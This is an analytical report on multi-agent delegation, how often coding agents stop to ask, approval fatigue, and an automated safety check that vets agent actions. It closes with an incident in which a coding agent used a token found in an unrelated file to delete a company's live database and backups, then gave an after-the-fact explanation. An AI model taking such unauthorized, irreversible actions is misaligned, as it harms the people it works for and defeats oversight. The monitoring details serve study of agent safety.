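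The system with subagents probably also read far more. In Anthropic's data, an agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many as a chat, which is nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using more tokens, whether one agent or several use them. Anthropic argues that separate contexts are what allow a system to use so many tokens on one question.

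Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*, trained a model with 30 billion parameters to delegate web research. Its BrowseComp score rose from 43.4 to 68.1. The original model never started a subagent, even with the same delegation tool and instructions. Without the tool, the trained model still scored 52.0 on a sample of the questions, compared with 43.5 for the original. About a third of the gain therefore seems to come from better research habits, and the rest from delegation. MiroThinker-1.7-mini, a model of the same size that manages its context in other ways, scored 67.9. This suggests that delegation helped mainly by keeping the context short.

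Instructions made a large difference for a model without this training. On 200 BrowseComp questions, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7 alone, 50.0 with a bare tool for starting subagents, and 57.7 with full instructions. The full instructions told the orchestrator to explain why each job mattered, what it had already established and which approaches it had ruled out. They also required subagents to cite a source for every important conclusion, so the orchestrator could check it.

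Ruan and colleagues' orchestrator can only delegate or finish. For each part of a task, it writes an instruction and chooses the context, tools and model for a new subagent. With Gemini 3 Flash, it averaged 71.6% on three tests of general, command-line and coding tasks, compared with 49.5% for the best of the existing agent programs. With DeepSeek V3.2, its lead was smaller, at 58.4% to 54.8%, and a simpler program beat it on the coding test by 84% to 76%. The experiments compared whole programs, so other design differences may also have affected the scores.

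### What a single agent can do instead

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lingming Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with one that could start subagents, at equal time and at equal cost. The agents had to build whole programs from a specification. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by only 1 to 5 percentage points and cost up to 3.8 times as much as a single agent.

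Subagents helped more on hard tasks, but a single agent could often get much of the same gain at lower cost. In some tasks, the agent had a working copy of the program it was supposed to reproduce. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent, given a one-sentence instruction to try out that copy first, got most of the gain from subagents at a fraction of the cost. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol checks its own work more, and subagents helped it less.

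In long sessions, a single agent also made faster early progress when it periodically cleared its conversation but kept its files. Subagents get this benefit automatically. Subagents also produced more modular code, with more files and shorter functions, which may be worth paying for if people will maintain the program. Otherwise, an operator should probably try a better instruction and an occasional fresh start before paying for a team of agents.

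### When the orchestrator doesn't know the subject

Looking up several unrelated facts seems ideal for delegation because each subagent can take one fact without waiting for another. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about the publication years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates, countries' economic growth and the launch years of products. Half of each question set covered older facts, which the models might remember, and the other half covered facts that became available after their training data ended.

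Four models answered questions under four conditions. They worked from memory, searched the web themselves, had to delegate every fact to a subagent, or could choose between delegating and answering from memory. In the last two conditions, the orchestrator could not search and received only each subagent's final answer. The subagents were copies of the same model.

| Arrangement | Older facts correct | Newer facts correct |
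|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent with search | 77% | 75% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% |

Delegation made no consistent difference on the older facts but lowered accuracy by about ten points on the newer ones. Across the 32 combinations of model, question set and period, forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 and better in ten. GPT-5 had the largest loss. On economic growth in 2025, it answered 89% of questions correctly alone, 43% with optional delegation and 35% with forced delegation. Qwen3-30B, the least accurate model when working alone, often did better with forced delegation, by as much as 25 points on new products.

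The subagents together could make twice as many searches as the single agent, so a shortage of searches overall doesn't explain the losses. But each subagent had only two searches, while a single agent could use fewer on easy facts and more on hard ones. The questions also covered at most five facts each, so a single agent's context may never have become long enough for separate contexts to help. The results are therefore weak evidence about jobs as large as finding every board member in an industry.

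### Bad briefs and unchecked answers

Many of the errors began in the orchestrator's brief to its subagent. An orchestrator tends to add details from memory to make a request clearer. If it does not recognize the item, it may describe something familiar with a similar name. When asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron. The subagent returned the song's release year, 2015, but the user had asked about the novel.

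When GPT-5 had to delegate and said whether an item was a book, a film or something else, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% for newer ones. A single agent also makes false assumptions, but when search results contradict those assumptions, it still has the user's original words, while a subagent has only the brief. In one case, GPT-5 described the 2026 novel *The Calamity Club* to its subagent as a film. The subagent found the novel in search results three times but kept looking for a film, and finally guessed 1913.

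The orchestrator accepted that guess. An orchestrator that doesn't know the subject can't tell from a year alone that something has gone wrong, and it hasn't seen the search results that would reveal the mistake. Its missing knowledge therefore weakens both the brief it writes and its check of the answer. The harm would be smaller if the subagent returned its evidence, as Lan and colleagues require.

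The orchestrators rejected correct answers in at most 0.3% of cases. More often, they wasted effort by delegating the same job again, which they did after 8.8% of correct answers about newer facts.

Orchestrators also failed to learn about obstacles. When a website blocked access, single agents got about 73% of the affected facts right, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. A single agent sees the block and can try another site, but a subagent may return a poor answer without mentioning it. Stojanovska and colleagues told subagents to report pages they couldn't open. This raised GPT-5's accuracy on recent economic growth by eight or nine points but lowered that of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, by about as much.

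Some of the details that orchestrators add are helpful, so forbidding them to add any wouldn't be a good solution either. For example, naming the author Kristen Ashley led a subagent to the right book called *Sebring*. A safer brief might quote the user's exact words and label the orchestrator's additions as guesses, but the study didn't test this. The study used models from 2025, and newer ones may write better briefs.

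### Measuring the choice to delegate

In *MS-EVAL*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured over-delegation and under-delegation separately. They wrote an ideal plan for each of 166 office tasks, such as preparing a presentation from a survey of research papers. The plans for 77 tasks used no subagents. The other 89 plans specified when to start subagents, which kinds to use and what each should do.

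The over-delegation rate is the share of the 77 tasks in which a model used subagents anyway, and the under-delegation rate is the share of the 89 in which it used none. A third score, calculated like Ask-F1, measures how well the subagents' jobs matched the plan. Every model also did the tasks without subagents. The last two columns of the table, derived from the published scores, show how delegating changed the number of tasks solved and the cost of solved tasks, counting only tasks in which the model delegated.

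| Model | Over-delegation | Under-delegation | Match with plan | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 64.9% | 8.9% | 51.1% | +3% | +47% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 59.7% | 15.7% | 47.6% | +19% | +60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57.1% | 16.8% | 47.4% | +2% | +102% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.8% | 50.5% | 34.1% | +29% | −4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | 7.8% | 41.0% | −26% | +165% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.8% | 39.3% | 31.4% | −15% | +93% |

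GPT-5.6 Sol started subagents in 72 of the 77 tasks that didn't call for them. On the tasks where it delegated, it solved about a quarter fewer than it did alone, at more than two and a half times the cost. Of the eight models tested, only Kimi K3 was more successful, faster and cheaper with delegation, and it delegated in only about a third of all tasks. The software came from Kimi's developer, Moonshot, which may have given Kimi an advantage.

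Ding and colleagues rank the models by an overall index, which multiplies how well a model's delegations match the plan by their average benefit in success, speed and cost. GLM-5.3 leads with 24.6%, and Kimi K3 comes fourth with 17.9% because its delegations matched the plans less well. An operator who cares about results would rank Kimi K3 above GLM-5.3.

The ideal plans may not deserve that much weight. When the researchers gave them to DeepSeek V4 Flash, it followed them almost perfectly. Compared with working alone, it solved about 2% fewer tasks and needed about 13% fewer sequential steps, at more than three times the cost. At least with this model, the plans increased speed but didn't improve results. If an operator isn't in a hurry, some of what counts here as under-delegation is a sensible way to save money.

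The researchers also reviewed individual runs and found 625 cases in which the setup with subagents did better than a single agent. In 305 of them, the main agent had done all the work itself, so the gain didn't come from delegation. They suggest that the different instructions sometimes led to a better solution, though chance differences between runs could also explain many of these cases. Of the remaining gains, the largest groups came from keeping heavy reading out of the main agent's context and from working in parallel.

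### Choosing helpers and combining their results

In *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator has to delegate. It can't use tools or answer by itself, and it sees only part of the material. It must divide the task, create subagents, choose a model for each from a fixed list and combine the results. The test has 400 examples of eight kinds of task, including downloading the right files from a confusing website and writing a long survey of research papers.

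GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.5 out of 100, and was best at six of the eight kinds of task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed with 43.5 and was best at the other two, reviewing papers and writing surveys. All the models did very poorly at finding the cause of software failures, where even GPT-5.4 scored only 10.

Most of the orchestrators did not also take the test alone, so their scores don't show whether delegating was worthwhile. Claude Haiku 4.5, an exception, averaged 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 alone. But it did better alone at downloading files (40.1 to 34.3), so a model that gains on average from delegating can still do worse on a particular kind of work.

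A model that judged the process scored orchestrators lower on combining results than on dividing or assigning work. Using more subagents didn't guarantee a faster result. Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with fewer, presumably because its subagents spent less time waiting or repeating each other's work.

When GPT-5.4 acted as an orchestrator, notes from earlier attempts raised its score on software failures from 10.0 to 16.4. The most useful notes described how well each available model had done at each kind of task. In *Agent-as-a-Router*, records of past results also helped a router choose.

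### What builders report

Early versions of Anthropic's research system delegated too much, sometimes starting 50 subagents for a simple query. Subagents also duplicated work when their instructions were vague. Given little more than "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025.

Anthropic found that agents were poor at judging how much effort a question needed, so it put rules in their instructions. Under these rules, looking up a simple fact takes one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A comparison might take two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and only complex research justifies more than ten subagents.

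According to Anthropic's 2026 guide, multi-agent systems use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent because the agents need copies of the same background, send each other messages and summarize their results. These systems also often take longer, even though the agents work in parallel, because they do so much more computing. Anthropic has seen teams spend months building elaborate systems, only to find that better instructions for a single agent worked equally well.

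Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advises companies on moving work from subagents back into the main agent. According to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German news report on the article, many companies copy their organization chart, with separate subagents for invoices, shipping and returns. Teams then build overlapping subagents and test only their own part, so nobody measures the overall result. Anthropic instead recommends a single agent that loads instructions and tools only when it needs them. In its customer projects, this often worked better than a team of subagents and was usually cheaper and faster. One unnamed customer measured about twice the speed.

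This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because Anthropic chose the examples. But the company charges by the token, so it has little commercial reason to exaggerate the case for using fewer agents.

### How training gives credit for a delegation

A developer can also use reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator to delegate better, as Elfeki and colleagues used it to teach a model to ask questions. Training this way is difficult because an attempt contains many decisions but often gets only one score.

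Suppose an orchestrator attempts the same task twice, first alone and then with five subagents. Both attempts succeed and score 1, so training doesn't favor either. If the score also subtracts a penalty for resources used, 0.05 for the first attempt and 0.25 for the second, the scores become 0.95 and 0.75. Training compares each score with the average, 0.85, so it makes the decisions in the first attempt more likely and those in the second less likely. This discourages over-delegation on that task, but it penalizes all five delegations equally, even if one of the subagents found the answer.

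Chenchen Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveys attempts to solve this problem. When every decision shares one score, the credit for a good decision gets spread over the bad ones. An attempt also doesn't reveal what would have happened without a particular subagent. To find out, a developer could return to the moment before the orchestrator started it and run the task several times with and without it:

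> credit for the delegation = average score with it − average score without it

If the orchestrator succeeds eight times out of ten whether or not it delegates, the delegation receives no credit and is penalized for the resources it uses. Such comparisons require many extra runs, each of which may involve several agents.

Developers can instead reward the orchestrator for intermediate results, such as dividing the task correctly or saving time through parallel work. These rewards take fewer resources to provide but are easier to earn without doing the task well. For example, a reward for running many subagents at once could teach a model to start useless ones.

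Zhang's clearest public example is Kimi K2.5, which can run up to 100 subagents. Lan and colleagues explain that Moonshot trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning and left the subagents unchanged. This makes credit easier to assign, because any improvement must come from the orchestrator's decisions. None of the 84 works that Zhang collected up to May 2026 explicitly trained the decision to stop with reinforcement learning, although an orchestrator that can't tell when it has enough will keep delegating.

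Instead of using reinforcement learning, Lan and colleagues recorded attempts by models whose instructions encouraged delegation, kept those that ended in a correct answer, and trained their own model to imitate them. Nothing in this process checks whether the orchestrator could have done a delegated part itself, so unnecessary delegations in successful attempts would also become training examples. This kind of training can teach a model how to delegate, but it is less suited to teaching it when not to.

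In one of Ruan and colleagues' experiments, a model read the task records, including the costs, after each round and revised the orchestrator's instructions. Success on general tasks rose by three percentage points, and the average cost fell by 18.5%.

### Which work to delegate

Separate contexts help most with jobs that require a lot of reading and a short answer. Anthropic suggests delegating when a job would add more than 1,000 tokens to the context, most of them irrelevant to the main task, and when the orchestrator can specify exactly what to extract. The delegated tasks should also be independent. Two subagents can research markets in Asia and Europe separately, but the agent that writes a software feature should also write its tests, because it already has the details of the feature in its context. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer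 used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

A subagent that only checks finished work is often worthwhile, since it needs little more than the work and the criteria. It may declare success after running one or two tests, so its instructions should require the full set of tests.

The orchestrator must also be able to describe the job without guessing, and to recognize a bad answer or at least check the evidence for it. If it can't, it should do the search itself or ask for sources along with the answer.

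Suppose the shop wants to know which couriers caused last year's 3,000 complaints about late deliveries. Subagents could each read a few hundred complaints and return counts for each courier with the order numbers, and the orchestrator could check a sample against the courier records. Delegation makes sense here because the work is mostly reading and each subagent can do its share independently.

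The $240 refund, by contrast, depends on a few short records that the agent has to consider together, and three subagents would mostly add opportunities to lose the customer's remark about her bank. If the shop let the support agent read the ledger, the agent could check for a returned payment itself. But the shop may have a good reason, such as privacy, to let only the billing agent see payment records. The support agent then has to ask the billing agent, even if a single agent with full access would be faster and more accurate.

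## Usage records: how often agents stop and how people respond

Companies that run agents can record how often the agents stop during real work and how people respond. These records don't show when an agent should have asked, which researchers do know in experiments where they deliberately leave a gap in the task. Most of the published counts come from coding agents, especially Anthropic's Claude Code.

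### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 Claude Code sessions, divided into turns. A turn starts with a user's message and ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted. As goals became more complex, both clarification questions from Claude Code and interruptions by people became more frequent, but the questions increased faster. On the most complex goals, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026). Claude Code asked less than half as often on the simplest goals.

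Anthropic had Claude sort the most common reasons on each side.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
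| To get credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About a quarter of Claude's stops were about access or permission, and most of the rest were requests for facts or preferences. In nearly a third of interruptions, people supplied context or corrections. In some of these cases Claude could presumably have asked first, but in others it had all the information it needed and made a mistake.

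As people gain experience, they also approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each action beforehand and experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. And because the product asks for approval by default, some of the rise in sessions without approvals may come from people finding the setting that turns approvals off.

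### Why the counts can't show good timing

Suppose Claude Code asks 164 questions in 1,000 complex turns, and exactly 164 of those turns needed one. The rate would be 16.4% whether every question came at the right moment or every question was unnecessary and the agent guessed in the 164 turns that mattered. HiL-Bench can distinguish these cases because its gaps are planted.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude "may not be stopping at the right moments" and may ask unnecessary questions. Claude asks more often in more complex turns, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. That is plausible, but complex turns usually have more steps, so an agent that asked at random, at a constant rate per step, would also ask more often in them.

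The rate also depends on what counts as a question. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to publish. People interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, more often than it stopped to ask for clarification (about 3%). These figures differ from the earlier ones partly because they cover tasks of all kinds. The researchers also seem to have counted only uses of a built-in question tool, which would leave out questions written at the end of an ordinary reply.

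Users in this collection also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. If a question could have prevented even a tenth of those complaints, Claude Code was asking far too little. But people often discover what they want only when they see a result, so a question might not have prevented some of them. The responses were also classified by a model, which agreed with human labels 79% of the time. The sample is unusual too, because one company's own repository supplied about 16% of the sessions, and work that developers abandoned entirely may be missing.

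Counts of this kind can be misleading. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a chat assistant that was redesigned. After the redesign, the share of replies that offered to connect the user to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, but the share of conversations that reached a person hardly changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%.

### How people respond to approval prompts

An approval prompt asks a person to allow one specific action, such as running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accept 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

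Anthropic suspects that many people approve commands by reflex. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove this, since most of the commands are probably safe and an attentive user would also accept nearly all of them. The comparison with plans doesn't prove it either, because a plan describes what the agent intends to do, while a typical prompt shows a raw command on one line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies as the least informative kind of request. People also have more opinions about plans, and may reject a safe one because they want a different feature. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

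Even a careful reader can't judge some approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Human review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports of file problems the paper analyzes. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

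The 97% also leaves out actions for which people no longer see a prompt. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working, so it would be wrong to treat these figures as evidence of trust.

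### A test with planted commands

To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a model decides whether each action may go ahead.

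The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the check blocked 937, or 89%. The published counts give the full breakdown.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 |

If a tester had reviewed every command the check allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The tester's review would have added almost nothing to the check, at least with people seeing as many prompts as these testers were.

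Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after seeing too many. But some of the decline may have occurred because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue also can't be the main reason testers approved so many dangerous commands, since they approved about 83% of them even early on.

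One objection is that Anthropic tested its own product shortly before making it the default. The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users because they worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably read more carefully, so 13.6% is likely too low for real work. The true figure is unknown, but it would have to be several times higher to approach the check's 89%.

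The experiment also didn't measure how often the check blocked acceptable actions, so a useless check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The best figures on this are in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an earlier version of the check. That version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, which is somewhat worse than the newer version did on planted mistakes. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found many more misses in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which tested an early version on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

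The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the check is better than asking people to approve every few steps. But he points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm. This approach doesn't depend on a person's or a model's judgment at the moment of approval.

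Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the check. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### When the check calls in a person

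Claude Code can read any file and edit those inside the project freely, but the check examines riskier actions such as shell commands. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user.

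After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If no user is present, it stops. This rule escalates based on a count, like the limit on rejected drafts in Anthropic's generator-verifier pattern. Three blocks in a row suggest that the agent is stuck on something it can't do safely. Mistaken blocks alone will seldom reach the limit of 20. If the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, 20 mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions. The user therefore goes back to approving actions when there is some reason to pay attention, which is rarely true of an ordinary approval prompt.

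The fallback counts only blocked actions, so it doesn't help when the check wrongly allows one. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Only the user could have settled what they had authorized. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

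### Do fewer requests protect better?

A supervisor who only approves or refuses actions is useful when she refuses a harmful one. Let d be the probability that she does so, and suppose she never refuses a harmless one. If an action is harmless with probability p, asking her prevents an average loss of (1 − p)dL and costs c. The agent should therefore ask when

> p < 1 − c/(dL)

If the supervisor is perfectly attentive, d is 1 and this is the basic escalation threshold. Suppose a harmful command is 100 times as bad as an approval prompt.

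| Chance that the supervisor stops a harmful action (d) | Escalation threshold | Ask if the risk of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99 | 1% |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | 0.94 | 6% |
| 5% (testers after 50 prompts) | 0.80 | 20% |

As her attention falls, the agent should ask her about fewer and riskier actions. That doesn't make the others safe. An action with a 15% risk of harm falls outside the last row because asking would do so little good, and going ahead would still be reckless. The agent needs a third option, such as finding a safer method, which is what Claude Code does after a block. (As before, the formula covers only actions the agent is allowed to take.)

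The formula treats d as fixed, but each request may lower it for the next. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in each of 100 sessions. In each session, ten actions are risky, with a 10% chance of harm each, and the other 90 have a 0.1% chance each. About 109 actions would be harmful in total. Suppose also that people stop 17% of harmful actions during the first 50 prompts of a session and 5% after that. If the agent asks about every action, people stop about 12 harmful ones. If it asks only about the ten risky actions in each session, they stop 17, with a tenth of the interruptions. If it asks about ten random actions in each session, they stop about two.

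In this example, most of the benefit comes from asking about the right actions, which requires the agent or the check to recognize risk. Cutting the number of prompts without choosing them better would make things worse. Even with the best selection, more than 80% of the harmful actions go ahead.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a tiring reviewer on 125 coding actions. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When fatigue began after 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through if the system escalated everything, and 42% got through at the best escalation rate, which was 64% of actions. When fatigue began after 50 reviews, 39% got through if the system escalated everything, and 22% got through at the best rate, which was 72%. Turan assumed the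 fatigue, so the simulation can't show that real reviewers behave this way. The best policy was still to escalate most actions, because about two thirds of those in the set needed approval or blocking. The best rate would be much lower for a set of ordinary actions, nearly all of them harmless.

Evidence from real reviewers is harder to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code submitted by agents to open-source projects, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approvals of human code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

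Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But reviewers would also comment less if the code had improved, even if they read it just as carefully. All the main agents received updates during the period, and the researchers did not directly measure whether the code improved. Reviewers who still withhold approval from more than half of what they see are also far from approving automatically.

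The case for removing routine prompts is therefore strong, because people stop few of the dangerous commands among them and an automatic check can stop many more. The stronger claim that people protect well against dangerous actions when agents ask them rarely and about the right things is mostly untested. Anthropic compared people with an automatic check, but nobody in the study saw only a few well-chosen requests. The closest evidence, the 17% figure from early in a session, is not encouraging. People might do better if a request explained the action's likely effect and why the agent was unsure, as a good escalation message does.

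### Handoffs to staff at Alibaba

In customer service, a worker who takes over from an agent inherits a whole conversation, often with someone who is already annoyed. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment conducted in August 2024 on Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. Of 647 service workers, 302 supervised an agent that dealt with standard requests while they continued to handle other chats themselves. The rest handled all their chats without the agent.

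For the standard requests, the agent shortened chats by about 15% and lowered customers' ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within a week.

The agent started 11,069 chats, and a person took over almost two thirds of them. Wang and colleagues compared each group, the chats a person took over and the chats no one did, with similar chats that people had handled from start to finish.

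| What happened | Share of chats | Length of chat | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a request beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

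(The paper reads its logarithmic estimates of length directly as percentages, which gives 64.6% for the last row. The table converts them.)

When the agent had reached the limit of its ability, the handoff took extra time, but the customer was as satisfied as if a person had handled the whole chat. Handoffs of frustrated customers went much worse. They tended to come later in the chat, and the workers made less effort afterwards. These workers sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about ten in the other two kinds of handoff, and took less initiative in finding information and offering solutions, though they showed as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers try less hard when a conversation already seems unlikely to end well, and that earlier handoffs would help.

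The experiment only partly supports that advice, because it randomized which workers had the agent but not which chats led to which kind of handoff. The researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics of the customer, the worker and the request, but they couldn't match a frustrated customer with one who would have become equally frustrated with a person. Some of the frustrated customers would have given low ratings anyway. The ratings in that row also come from only 446 chats, including the comparison group.

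The last row shows that a chat without a handoff is not always a success. These customers came back no more often than others, so the agent had probably solved most of their problems, but they were nearly as dissatisfied as the frustrated group. Some may have wanted a person and never got one, while others may have disliked how the agent wrote.

For the workers with the agent, ratings also rose by 0.09 points on the chats they handled entirely themselves, and they switched away to other conversations less often. The gain is small, but it came from relieving them of only a small share of their work. This result fits the idea that a receiver's attention is limited.

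The Alibaba results are a reason for the shop's support agent to contact the supervisor as soon as it sees that $240 is over its cap. If it first argues about half-returned bundles, the supervisor will have to calm the customer down as well as decide on the refund.

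## Incident reports: agents that should have stopped and asked

When an agent carries on without asking and does serious damage, the people affected often publish an account of it. These accounts describe a single decision in much more detail than usage records can, but their writers usually have a stake in who gets blamed.

### A deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using a coding agent for a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6.

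According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. This required a token, a digital key that proves a program has permission to act, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for deletions. With a single command, the agent deleted PocketOS's live database and its backups within nine seconds.

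The next morning, rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails, because his latest usable backup was three months old. Railway recovered the data a few days after the deletion, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

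The agent had two reasons to stop and ask. It had no working credentials, and it didn't know which environment the volume belonged to. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the volume had the same name in staging and in production, the live system. The agent might have identified the environment by checking, but it should have asked Crane for credentials, which would have been an ordinary request for a coding agent.

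It also lacked authority, because nobody had asked it to delete anything. That would have been true even if the volume had held only test data, though hardly anyone would have minded. Lack of ability is the least convincing explanation, because Crane stresses that he was paying for Anthropic's flagship model, so he had no obviously stronger one to call in.

Crane then asked the agent to explain the deletion. It replied that it had guessed only staging would be affected, and that it "should have asked you first or found a non-destructive solution". This "confession", which news stories emphasized, is weak evidence of the agent's reasons, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards from the text in its context and may produce whatever apology the question seems to invite. Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. The agent's statement that it checked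 nothing before deleting is more useful, because someone with the trajectory could confirm it.

The agent also quoted a rule it had supposedly broken, which forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requests them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. The agent may have connected the rule with its action only after Crane asked.

### Tokens, delays and backups

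Crane blames Cursor for advertising safeguards that didn't work, and he considers Railway's faults arguably worse. He says that every Railway token can do everything and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, replied for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that customers could already create tokens limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

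A narrower token might not have prevented the database's deletion. The limits Abdelwahab describes for these tokens restrict where a token works, but Crane wanted one that could only manage domains. If the domains belonged to the live system, a token limited to that project could probably still have deleted the project's storage.

Information Age reports that when critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it". That's a fair description of what happened, but anyone who leaves a working key where an agent can find it has to allow for the agent using it.

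The other two causes were in how Railway deleted data, not in permissions. A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but a program that sent the same command deleted it at once. Railway knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its help forum, an employee explains it to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. Railway has since added the delay for programs too. Railway also deleted the backups along with the volume, as described in its documentation. It kept copies at another site for disasters, but Crane didn't know whether anyone could recover his data from them.

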